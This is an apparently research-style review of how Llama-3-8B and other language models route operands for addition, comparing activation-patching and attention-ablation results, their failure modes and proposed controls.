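For $A+B-C$, the model needed eight heads to keep 95.0%, including the four that contributed most above. Removing the head for the third number, with five others still active, cut accuracy only from 91.5% to 83.5%. The model can't calculate $A+B-C$ without $C$, so if that head reads $C$ in this task too, at least one of the other five must also be able to supply it.

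### What does block 16 do?

The two studies agree on where routing ends but not on what block 16 does. If block 16 delivered the second operand in Yan's prompts and block 17 the first, non-last patches after block 16 should give answers that combine the source's first operand with the target's second. With 512+130 as the source and 347+76 as the target, the patched model would answer 512+76=588. Yan instead reports that about 99% of non-last patches at layers 0 to 16 transfer the source's answer.

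If 0.99 is an average over 17 depths, it could hide a minority of mixed answers after block 16, but not a majority. Even with perfect transfer at the other 16 depths, complete failure after block 16 would lower the average to 0.94. For the average to round to 0.99, transfer after block 16 would have to be at least about 75%.

A difference in layer numbering doesn't explain the discrepancy either. In Yan's table, the last position goes from no control over the answer to full control in a single block, while Mamidanna and colleagues find two blocks that the answer depends on. Shifting every label by one would change the number of Yan's block, but the whole change would still happen in one block.

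Research on Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, suggests that patching a whole state can reveal operands arriving separately. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?". They copied the last position's whole state after block 16 from that prompt into "What day is five days after Thursday?". The model then answered "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday. Over 4,096 pairs of weekday questions, it combined the first question's number of days with the second question's starting day 81% of the time. This indicates that the number of days had reached the last position by the end of block 16 but the starting day had not.

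The source's complete answer transferred only after about block 19, when information about the day had also reached the last token. Routing clearly takes more than one block in this task, and a researcher can show this with an ordinary last-token patch as long as they count the mixed answers.

For plain addition, Feucht and colleagues used a finer method called distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace of the state (here at most 16 dimensions) so that swapping only that part between two prompts changes one chosen quantity. They applied it at the last position after every attention and MLP sublayer. Just before the MLP in block 19, they could replace either operand of "a+b=" in 62–64% of test pairs, compared with over 98% for the day and the number of days in the weekday questions. They attribute the lower figures to the operands of an addition being more "fused" by that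 point. Just after that MLP, they could replace the sum in 96.6% of pairs.

If the two models are similar, this fits a boundary at block 17 quite well, since attention would deliver the operands shortly before the MLP that does much of the adding. Feucht and colleagues found that removing only 28 neurons in that MLP cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. But this doesn't explain the role of block 16 in Llama-3-8B.

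### Measurements that would settle it

There are at least four things block 16 might do in Yan's prompts, and they would produce different results. As before, the source is 512+130 and the target is 347+76.

| What block 16 does | Last-token patch after block 16 | Non-last patch after block 16 | Last position can't read other tokens in block 16 | States after block 16 replaced with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
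| Brings in the second operand | 477 | 588 | Fails | Fails |
| Brings in only what all additions share | 423 | 642 | Fails | Still correct |
| Brings in nothing the answer needs | 423 | 642 | Still correct | Still correct |
| Collects the operands at the equals sign, where block 17 reads them | 423 | 642 | Still correct | Fails |

Yan's patching results rule out the first row as the usual mechanism. The single-layer removals by Mamidanna and colleagues count against the last two rows, if their findings also hold for Yan's prompts. Only the second row fits both sets of results. The shared information could be the operation, since Nikankin and colleagues found attention heads that copy information from the operator's position to the final position.

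This explanation doesn't work for three-number sums. The averages there keep everything that sums of the same form share, and the model still fails with 16 waiting blocks. For the explanation to hold for two-number sums, Llama-3-8B would have to use block 16 to deliver operands when there are three numbers and only shared information when there are two. That is possible, but the difference might also come from the word "Calculate", the larger numbers or an error in one of the papers.

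In all four cases, block 17 is still the last block needed for the answer. The cases differ in whether the operands arrive in one step or two.

Collecting the missing data would take little compute. With 1,000 pairs, running both kinds of patch after blocks 15, 16 and 17 takes 6,000 short runs, which would measure how often each of 423, 477, 588 and 642 (or its equivalent for the pair) appears at each depth. The third and fourth experiments in the table need only one prompt per run. Publishing the accuracy for every ablation start, and stating whether blocks are counted from 0 or from 1, would also remove the doubt about the numbering.

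## Errors the interventions introduce and the controls that expose them

Patching and ablation put a model into states that ordinary prompts don't produce, so part of any result may be a reaction to the intervention itself. The model may fail because the intervention damages it, even though it didn't need the missing information (false collapse). It may succeed because other components compensate for the loss, even though it normally relies on the removed part (false dispensability). A patch may also produce the source's answer by a route the model doesn't normally use (false transfer).

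In Yan's results for Llama-3-8B, the near-zero accuracy with attention off from block 17 could be a false collapse, though the high accuracy with attention off from block 18 can't be. The boundary depends on the contrast between these two results. Yan reports negative controls for the later experiments, which edit single digits of the answer using learned rotations. Those edits failed with random or mismatched rotations, as they should. The two tests that locate the boundary have no such controls.

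### When the intervention breaks the model

The clearest example comes from the reduced model of Mamidanna and colleagues, in which averaged states replace the first 15 blocks. They also tried four alternatives to these averages.

| State given to each token after 15 blocks | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Average over other sums with the same token and operators | 99.5% on $A+B+C$ |
| The token's original embedding | 0% |
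| Average over prompts whose other tokens are random | 0% |
| Result of attending only to itself and the first token | 0% |
| Result of processing the token alone, after the opening marker | 0% |

All five methods stop the numbers from mixing, so they would give the same accuracy if nothing else affected it. A researcher who had tried only one of the last four would have wrongly concluded that the model needs to move information about the operands within the first 15 blocks.

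Mamidanna and colleagues say that raw embeddings and averages over random tokens fail because they are unlike the states that later blocks normally receive. They say the other two methods fail because they leave out background computation about the structure of the sum. But all four alternatives leave out that computation, since none of them encodes that "34" is the middle number of an addition. Missing context alone could therefore explain every failure.

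An unnatural state isn't always harmful. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that zero and mean ablation use values that the model never produces. The averages in the first row are just as artificial, yet the model works almost perfectly with them.

In a sweep over waiting blocks, a false collapse makes accuracy drop too early, so the model appears to need the operands at the last position sooner than it does. In a cumulative attention ablation, a false collapse instead keeps accuracy low for start blocks at which the last position already has everything it needs, so the boundary is too late, and later than the one from patching. The outputs can help identify the problem, because a model that lacks one operand will probably still output a number, while a badly damaged one may output anything.

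### Choosing a replacement that does less damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's output can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information that makes later components either treat the prompt as a different one or produce nonsense because the information conflicts too strongly with the rest of the state. A routing boundary should depend only on deletion.

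To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output of a component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\,\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at the constant $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. This method is called optimal ablation. Because $a$ is the same for every prompt, it removes all the prompt-specific information the component contributed.

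Of all replacements that ignore the prompt, the constant that minimises expected loss does the least damage on average. A random replacement can't do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the values it might take, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from zeros, means or random samples must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on single attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The third column below shows the median component's damage under optimal ablation relative to its damage under each method. The last column shows how close each method's ranking of the components was to the ranking from matched prompts.

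| Method | Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage, relative to this method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over prompts for the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Value from another random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched prompt with different names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing the median component's output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Random samples also did more damage than averages, even though the model really produced each sampled value. A value from another prompt is natural but wrong for the current one, an error called spoofing.

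Zero isn't neutral, because later components can read it as a strong signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show this for models that judge statements true or false. They pair each statement with a version of opposite truth value and place any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the average of the component's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. The original activation has $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint has $\lambda = 0$, and the partner's activation has $\lambda = -1$.

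Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = 2(2-0)/(1-3) = -2$, a stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives $\lambda = +2$, which exaggerates the correct signal. Both ablations push the model towards "false".

Yan zeroed the attention output of 15 whole blocks with almost no loss of accuracy, so zeroing is not always as harmful as these results suggest. The damage depends on the model, the task and the depth. It is unclear whether accuracy collapses when block 17 is also zeroed because the model loses information it needs or because the accumulated zeroing damages its computation. Optimal ablation could test this by replacing each ablated block's attention output with a learned constant vector. If accuracy stayed near zero from block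 17 even with the best constants, damage would be a very unlikely explanation.

Such a test would need separate prompts for training and measurement, and a new set of constants for each start block. Li and Janson begin with the averages and improve them by gradient descent, which may not find the best values, so a failure would be strong evidence but not proof. If the model succeeded, the constants couldn't have supplied the operands, since they are the same for every sum, but they could have made the later MLPs work in a way they normally don't.

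### Why removing one part changes the size of the others

Removing attention outputs also affects normalisation. Before each sublayer and before the unembedding, Llama models divide the residual vector by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size. Write the vector as $r + a$, where $a$ is what attention would have added. Removing $a$ multiplies the normalised contribution of $r$ by

$$\frac{\text{rms}(r + a)}{\text{rms}(r)}$$

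If $a$ and $r$ are perpendicular and have lengths 6 and 8, their sum has length 10. Removing $a$ reduces the length to 8, so everything that remains is 25% larger after normalisation than it would be with $a$ present.

At the final normalisation, this rescaling multiplies all the scores from $r$ by the same factor, so it can't change which of them is highest. It therefore leaves exact-match accuracy unchanged there, though it can change a logit difference. Earlier in the network, the rescaled vector goes into an MLP, which can respond differently to a larger input. The MLP's output is also added to a shorter residual vector, so its relative effect is larger. Over 15 blocks, such changes could add up to a false collapse or partly hide a real loss.

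Researchers can check this by using the scaling factors from the intact run instead of the new ones. Those factors depend on the prompt, so each passes one number from the intact run to the ablated one. This is very unlikely to reveal the sum, but averaging the factors over many prompts removes the possibility.

### When other components make up for the loss

Interpretability researchers call compensation after an ablation "self-repair". In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported it between the layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda extended the work to several model families in 2024. According to *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), Rushing and Nanda found two partial causes: the rescaling by normalisation and a set of "anti-erasure" neurons. These are late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head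 is ablated.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a good measure of how misleading self-repair can be. In GPT-2 small, they removed the three heads that directly raise the score of the correct name in sentences like those about John and Mary. The margin over the competing name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. For two components $u$ and $v$, the difference between joint and separate removal is

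$$I_{uv} = \delta_{uv} - \delta_u - \delta_v$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the output after removing what the subscript lists. If the two components can stand in for each other, $\delta_u$ and $\delta_v$ may both be close to zero while $\delta_{uv}$ is large.

Recent papers disagree about the cause. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become important after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing new switches on. In their account, some components always push against the main signal, and weakening that signal reduces their opposition. They write a component's contribution to the answer as

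$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal and a negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes it. In four models, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalisation. Gong and colleagues likewise found that holding normalisation fixed made the backup heads easier to identify, so rescaling doesn't seem to explain their result.

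*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both accounts may be partly right. The study removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the prompt. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, as expected if those heads had already been counteracting the removed head's output. The backup heads' net response also grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the selected backup heads didn't reproduce that growth, so the response must depend on other routes too.

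Whatever the mechanism, ablating a single layer can make attention look dispensable when it isn't. Garg and Beck trained transformers that contain attention but no MLPs to continue number sequences. In their ten-layer model, removing all eight heads of one layer left accuracy close to normal when they averaged over the choice of layer. The model can't do the task without attention, yet on average it could do without any one layer of it. (An average like this could still hide one layer that matters a lot.)

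Compensation can also hide a component's effect within a single experiment. Kramár and colleagues split a component's total effect into a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through later components, which can nearly cancel each other. In two of the worst cases they found, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total.

A cumulative attention ablation is less vulnerable to self-repair. Only the MLPs can compensate, and they can't supply information that the last position lacks, so self-repair can't make the ablation boundary too early. It can, however, make late attention seem to contribute nothing in the intact model.

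A researcher can look for such compensation by comparing how much each late MLP adds to the correct sum's score with attention on and off. A large increase when attention is off would suggest that the MLPs are compensating for its loss. In a stricter check, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but froze the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. The equivalent check for addition, freezing the late MLPs, wouldn't work because their normal outputs contain the answer and would put 423 back into the ablated run.

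An ablated model can also be right because it favours the correct answer whatever the prompt. In a small, informal forum experiment, Qwen1.5-1.8B had to name the fruit missing from a repeated list. The answer was "Mango" for one prompt and "Orange" for the other. Removing one layer's attention left 92.6% of the margin for "Mango" on the first prompt, but on the second the margin for "Orange" fell from 10.72 to almost nothing. The experimenter concluded that the first prompt has backup routes. However, the ablated model may just lean towards "Mango". Removing the layer's attention cut the difference between the two prompts, measured as Mango's margin over Orange, by more than half, from 20.07 to about 8.6. One pair of prompts can't settle which explanation is right. A test needs many different answers, such as hundreds of possible sums, so that a preference for one of them can't hide the damage.

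### When a patch transfers the answer for the wrong reason

A last-token patch must succeed after the final block, so perfect transfer there is not evidence of how the model works. A patch at an earlier layer is more informative, but it still copies everything in the state at once, including the operands and the sum. The sixteen perfect scores that Yan reports for layers 17 to 32 are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, and they are informative mainly because they show that perfect transfer begins at layer 17.

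Transfer can also come from a general bias towards one answer. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) studied speech models that often fail to use tone of voice, for example to tell a question from a statement. Patching the state at the answer position biased the models towards the expected class but didn't selectively restore correct answers. With only two possible answers, such a bias looks like successful transfer whenever it favours the expected answer. Strict transfer on addition problems is much less vulnerable to this error, because a general bias can't produce 642 for one source and 517 for another.

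A subtler problem is that interventions often create states outside the model's normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that copying single coordinates between states will eventually produce such states, for most shapes the set of natural states could have. It also reports finding them in practice with several common methods. A whole-state patch avoids the problem at the patched position, because the model really produced the copied vector, but the combination is still unusual because that vector conflicts with the rest of the target prompt.

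Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions that produce unusual states succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test and became active only when an intervention produced an unusual state. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

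The distance between a patched state and natural ones was a poor warning sign that a patch had succeeded through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a hidden-pathway success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46, because hidden-pathway successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones were.

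Liu and Chen got better results from a check on later blocks. They reran those blocks with every MLP neuron held within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They consider the second case unsolved.

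For addition, the check would compare a patched run that outputs 642 with normal runs that output 642. There are 641 ways to write 642 as a sum of two positive whole numbers, counting both orders, so the normal runs should give a reasonable estimate of each neuron's range.

Patching whole states without training is probably safer than using a trained method such as distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used to swap operands in Llama-3.1-8B. On the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of that method's successes went mainly through planted pathways when those pathways were present during training and easy to detect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about choosing "is" or "are", about 30% of the successes of a restricted version of the method at the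 final token depended on unusual activity.

Simple distance checks remain common. *reward-lens*, for example, flags a patched state when its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the natural spread in each direction, exceeds 2. Llama-3-8B's residual vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and the typical distance in a normal distribution of that size is about 64, so this threshold would flag nearly every natural state unless the distance is rescaled.

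In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3 kept the cosine similarity between patched and original states above 0.99 and the length of the state within about 10% of the original. The paper describes both results as well within the natural range, but 90% of pairs of natural states had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. Cosine similarity is also too coarse to show much if natural states are this similar to one another. The paper's better argument is that the interventions shifted states by similar amounts at different positions but had a causal effect specific to one of them.

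### A set of controls for addition

The controls below use 347+76 as the target prompt unless the table gives another, and they assume a boundary at block 17. All of them take little compute compared with the main sweeps.

| Control | Expected result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a prompt's states into a second run of the same prompt | The same answer and scores at every depth | A bug in saving or replacing states |
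| Early null: last-token patch from 512+130 before block 1 | Always 423 | Wrong position or wrong layer |
| Equal answers: last-token patch from 400+23 | 423 at every depth | 476 or 370: only one operand has arrived. Anything else: possible damage |
| Unrelated source: last-token patch from ordinary text that ends in a space | 423 disappears after block 17 | Later attention still brings in the operands |
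| MLPs off in blocks 18–32, attention on | Accuracy collapses | The ablation isn't working, or the answer is complete by block 17 |
| Attention off in blocks 17–31 instead of 18–32 | Accuracy collapses | The model doesn't need block 17 when block 32 can attend to the operands |
| Attention off from block 18 in a task that needs late attention | Accuracy falls well below normal | The test can't detect late routing, or the task doesn't need it |
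| Zeros and averages over other prompts, for every start block | Both curves rise at the same block | If zeros need a later start, they are causing a false collapse |

Pairs with equal answers are usually unsuitable for measuring transfer, but here they work as a control. The patched model should output 423 unless the patch damages the computation or arrives only partially, leaving the model to combine one operand from each prompt. A wrong answer that matches such a combination indicates partial arrival, and any other wrong answer indicates damage.

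Patching from the unrelated source is harder to interpret before the boundary. If the patched model no longer answers 423, the last position may have lost information about the task rather than the operands. After the boundary the prediction is clear, because the copied state contains neither 347 nor 76 and an output of 423 would have to come from later attention.

Ablating blocks 17–31 and ablating blocks 18–32 both affect 15 blocks, so if only the second leaves accuracy intact, the number of ablated blocks can't explain the difference. Mamidanna and colleagues made a similar comparison for heads. In the full Llama-3-8B, removing the 59 least important of the 64 heads in blocks 16 and 17 left accuracy on three-number addition at 98.8%. Removing the other five as well reduced it to 0.8%. They chose the heads by their effect, so the comparison isn't random, but it shows that removing many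 heads in those blocks isn't harmful in itself.

Matching the number of components is only a rough control, because some removals disturb the model more than others. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three original heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output distribution. Removing these sets didn't reveal the known backup heads. The score for identifying them was 0.40, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.94 when the original three were removed. A researcher testing a boundary could similarly match ablations by how far each moves the last position's state.

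The hardest control to set up is a task that needs late attention, because the evidence that any candidate needs it comes from similar interventions. One option is Minder and colleagues' prompts telling the model to rely on a false capital, because last-token patches on them took effect mainly between blocks 25 and 29. But patching can place a boundary too late, so the model may not need late attention for these prompts. A sensible approach is to try several tasks and look for at least one on which the same ablation code produces a clear failure.

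### What to report

A reader needs the following to check a boundary or compare it with another one:

- The exact model, numerical precision and prompt, including spaces and the resulting tokens.
- Whether block numbers start from 0 or 1, whether a patch comes before or after the numbered block, and the first and last block of each ablation.
- The number of prompts and pairs, how often each prompt appears, and the share that the correctness filter removed.
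- The replacement values, and the prompts used to calculate any averages or learned constants.
- Results with intervals at every depth, for both kinds of patch and every type of ablation.
- How often the model outputs the source's answer, the target's answer, a mixture of the two, another number or no number.
- The expected and actual result of each control, including any that failed.
- The code and, if possible, the output of every run.

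## How the boundary changes with task, prompt and model

The boundary at block 17 was measured in one model, with one way of writing a sum. Two points on the ablation curve are enough to check whether it holds for another kind of prompt. If the model fails with attention off from block 17 onward but succeeds with it off from block 18 onward, the boundary is in the same place. If it succeeds both times, the boundary is earlier. If it fails both times, either the boundary is later or the ablation does more damage on these prompts, and the researcher needs to try later start blocks.

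To test whether wording alone moves the boundary, a researcher can write each sum in both wordings and keep only the sums the model gets right in both, so that harder numbers can't explain a difference. A stricter test copies the last position's state from one wording to the other. If a researcher copies the state from "512+130 = " into "The sum of 347 and 76 is " and the model outputs 642, the last position must hold the operands or their sum in a form that the later blocks can use under either wording.

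### The same sums in other words

Mamidanna and colleagues tested different wordings of the problems on their reduced version of Llama-3-8B, keeping its 15 waiting blocks and 2 transfer blocks fixed. The full model gets at least 99% of the problems right in every style except bare symbols. The last two columns show how many of those problems the reduced model also gets right.

| Style | Example | Addition | Subtraction |
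|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 34+56= | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| Verbal | The sum of 34 and 56 is | 100% | 100% |
| Question | What is the sum of 34 and 56? Answer: | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction | If you add 34 to 56, you will get | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem | John has 34 cookies. Jane has 56 cookies. Together they have | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python | a = 34; b = 56; print(a + b) # should print | 0.1% | 2.0% |

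The verbal sums and the questions don't need cross-token attention after block 17. Their boundary could be earlier, because a fixed transfer stage gives only an upper limit on it.

The reduced model restricts the early blocks as well as the late ones, and either restriction could cause the collapse on word problems and Python. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that the boundary is later for these tasks.

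In the Python prompt, for example, the full model might copy 34 from the first assignment to the "a" inside the print statement, where the last position then reads it. The waiting and transfer stages cut off this route, even if the full model completes it well before block 17. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these prompts need additional components for understanding language or code. That seems right, but it doesn't establish the depth at which those components work.

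To test the routing boundary alone, a researcher would leave the first 17 blocks untouched and restrict attention from block 18 onward. If the model then solved the Python prompts, the boundary for those prompts would be at block 17 or earlier, and the early restrictions would have caused the collapse.

The fixed subgraph also does worse on some other operations. It keeps 71.0% of Llama-3-8B's correct multiplications and 88.7% of its correct divisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 50.3% and 77.9%. Again, either later routing or the waiting stage could explain the losses.

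Llama-3-8B's poor results on $A-B+C$, by contrast, seem to come from the model rather than the operation. Llama-3.1-8B answers 97.7% of these problems correctly, and the same subgraph keeps 96.7% of those correct answers.

### Earlier and wider transfer in Pythia and GPT-J

Mamidanna and colleagues repeated the search on two older open models, Pythia-6.9B (32 blocks) and GPT-J-6B (28 blocks), using only two-number problems because both models are very poor at longer ones. Accuracy holds up reasonably well with at most about 11 waiting blocks, and the transfer stage must be longer than in Llama.

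| Model | Waiting blocks | Transfer blocks | Correct additions kept | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1–15 | 16–17 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1–9 | 10–16 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 1–9 | 10–17 | 64.7% | 55.9% |

The transfer starts six blocks earlier than in Llama but ends at almost the same block. For GPT-J, the range roughly matches the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues found important by patching.

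These boundaries are much less certain than Llama's. In both older models, the full and reduced versions are both right on only about 36% of additions, and accuracy changes gradually as the two stages get longer or shorter. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these models transfer information less efficiently. Each sum may instead have a sharp boundary in a different place, so that accuracy changes gradually only when averaged across sums. Recording the boundary for each prompt separately would distinguish these two explanations. The models may also barely get many of these sums right, in which case slight damage from the intervention could change the answer.

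### Negation, where late attention does harm

Switching off attention in the late layers doesn't change the answer, but in the sentences with "not" that Zhou and colleagues studied, doing so often corrects the answer.

The dataset has 162 questions, each written in four templates, giving 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in a word such as "not" or "indeed". After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model should prefer "dog" to "frog", and after the version with "indeed" it should prefer "frog". A prompt counts as correct if the right one of these two candidates has the higher logit, so guessing would score 50%.

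The six base models scored 91.8–96.5% on the affirmative prompts but only 45.2–57.6% on the negated ones. Adding "not" still shifted the logit difference towards the right answer in 95.1–97.8% of pairs, but the shift wasn't always large enough to change which candidate ranked first.

Zhou and colleagues then restricted attention to the first and current tokens in every block from a chosen start block to the last, and tried every start block. The table gives the best result for each model.

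| Model | Intact, negated prompts | Late attention restricted | First restricted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Picking the best of 28 to 42 start blocks on the same prompts used to measure these gains exaggerates them somewhat. A rise of 17 points is too large to explain that way, but the rises of 8 or 9 points in the two Qwen models are less certain, because the 648 prompts come from only 162 questions.

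The restriction did little harm to the affirmative prompts, which were already close to their normal accuracy at the best start block. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut" heads that promote words associated with the noun. Such a head raises the score of "frog" after "amphibian" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Across OLMo-2's pretraining checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then partly recovered, so the bias probably forms long before any fine-tuning.

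Applying the logit lens at the best layer, which also skips the late MLPs, raised Llama-3.1 to only 53.6%. Much of the larger gain therefore seems to depend on those MLPs turning information already at the last position into the right answer.

That information arrives in two steps. By about layer 4, a linear classifier can detect almost perfectly whether the noun's position has received information about "not". Attention in the middle layers, peaking around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, then brings the combined meaning of "not" and the noun to the last position. For instance, when the prompt contains "not gas", the attention output promotes "solid".

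To measure how common this is, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check the ten most promoted tokens from each of nine layers. It found a word related to the negated meaning in over 80% of prompts, and found words related to the noun itself among the most suppressed tokens in over 30%. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since there were 90 tokens to search for each prompt, but the peak at layer 14 coincides with the layers where ablation harms performance most.

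Restricting attention from block 17 onward changes Llama-3.1's preferred answer on at least 17% of negated prompts. The model needs this late attention to reproduce its usual wrong answers, but it can give many of the right answers without it. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model needs late attention to answer correctly.

Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly at baseline would hide this improvement completely. This matters little for addition, where Llama-3-8B has almost no errors to correct. For tasks where a model is often wrong, reports of a boundary should include a second curve showing accuracy on all prompts.

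### Multiple choice: the answer first, then its letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patched the last position while models answered multiple-choice questions. The source and target prompts contain the same question but list the correct option in different places. If "yellow" is option A in one prompt and option B in the other, a successful patch switches the output letter.

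In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 blocks, the patch began to determine the answer at layer 24. This happened both on a simple task of copying a colour from the prompt and on HellaSwag, a harder benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Patching layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag, but the depth barely changed with the difficulty of the question. Patching individual components traced most of the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head.

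Changing the labels made a large difference. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, the patch determined the answer only at layer 29. Consistent with this, the logit lens showed that the intermediate state first favoured A, B, C or D, although none of those labels was in the prompt, and switched to the right label at layer 29.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched from a prompt labelled with letters into one labelled with numbers, keeping the correct option in the same position. This too worked only from layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode which option is correct, and layer 29 its label.

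If so, layer 24 may not be the routing boundary even for ordinary A–D questions. The two prompts in the first experiment have the same four letters in the same order, so, as with the plus sign in addition, a patch at layer 24 would succeed even if attention at layer 29 still had to look up the letter. A cumulative attention ablation starting just after layer 24 would settle this, because it should fail if the model still has to look up the letter and succeed if the model produces A to D by default.

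It is unclear whether the reported layer numbers start from 0 or 1. The description of the method counts from 1, but the last of the 32 layers is layer 31 in the results. Layer 24 could therefore be the 24th or 25th block, and layer 29 could be the 29th or 30th.

### Late attention in longer answers

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used less specialised tasks to test Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which each have 32 blocks. They removed every attention sublayer from a chosen layer to the last and kept the feed-forward sublayers.

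When asked to name a country's capital, the models performed about normally if attention removal started after roughly 20 to 25 layers. On SQuAD, where the model has to extract an answer from a paragraph, Llama2-7B performed adequately if removal started after 27 layers, but Mistral and Yi never fully regained normal performance, wherever removal started. A likely reason is that answers copied from a paragraph often have several tokens, and the model may need to attend to the paragraph again for each one.

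They also replaced the state of the country's name with the state of another country's name from a second prompt. When they did this before a certain layer, the model named the second country's capital. In the top third of the network, the replacement didn't change the answer. This shows the layer at which the name's position stops affecting the answer, but the information could still be at a token in between rather than at the last position.

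Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's arithmetic result seems to contradict Yan's. On sums and differences of single digits, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, fell to chance level no matter where the removal of attention began. They suggest that the model needs attention all the way through because every token matters so much in arithmetic.

In another experiment, Llemma performed about as well as usual when the states of all earlier tokens were replaced with random vectors in the top 10% of layers, so the last position must already have had the information it needed. The collapse from removing attention in those layers is therefore probably a false collapse, caused by damage from the removal itself.

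This doesn't put Llemma's boundary as early as Llama-3-8B's. Random vectors inserted at lower layers reduced accuracy, and the curve rose steadily without a clear step. Llemma may read the operands over more layers, or the noise may disturb it. Allowing attention only to the first and current tokens would be a fairer test than removing attention or adding noise.

A milder experiment, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call freezing, keeps the earlier tokens' states fixed from some layer onward but still lets the last position read them. Freezing from about layer 16 did little harm to Llemma's performance, so further processing at the earlier positions was evidently unnecessary after that layer, although the last position could still have been reading from them.

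In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time at the earlier positions, and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. This is stronger evidence than a small average effect would be, because they reported the largest effect across the prompts.

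Later tokens thus make little use of what the second half of the network adds at earlier positions. Skipping a layer leaves the existing residual stream in place, so later tokens can still use what the first half added there, and the result is compatible with late routing.

Their erasure experiment comes closer to measuring the boundary. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state at one layer with an average over many positions and problems, which removes the information specific to that token. For a basic arithmetic question, all tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and replacing their states in later layers had minimal effect. This agrees well with the boundary for addition, but the result comes from a single example. Erasing one token at a time could also miss information that other positions also hold.

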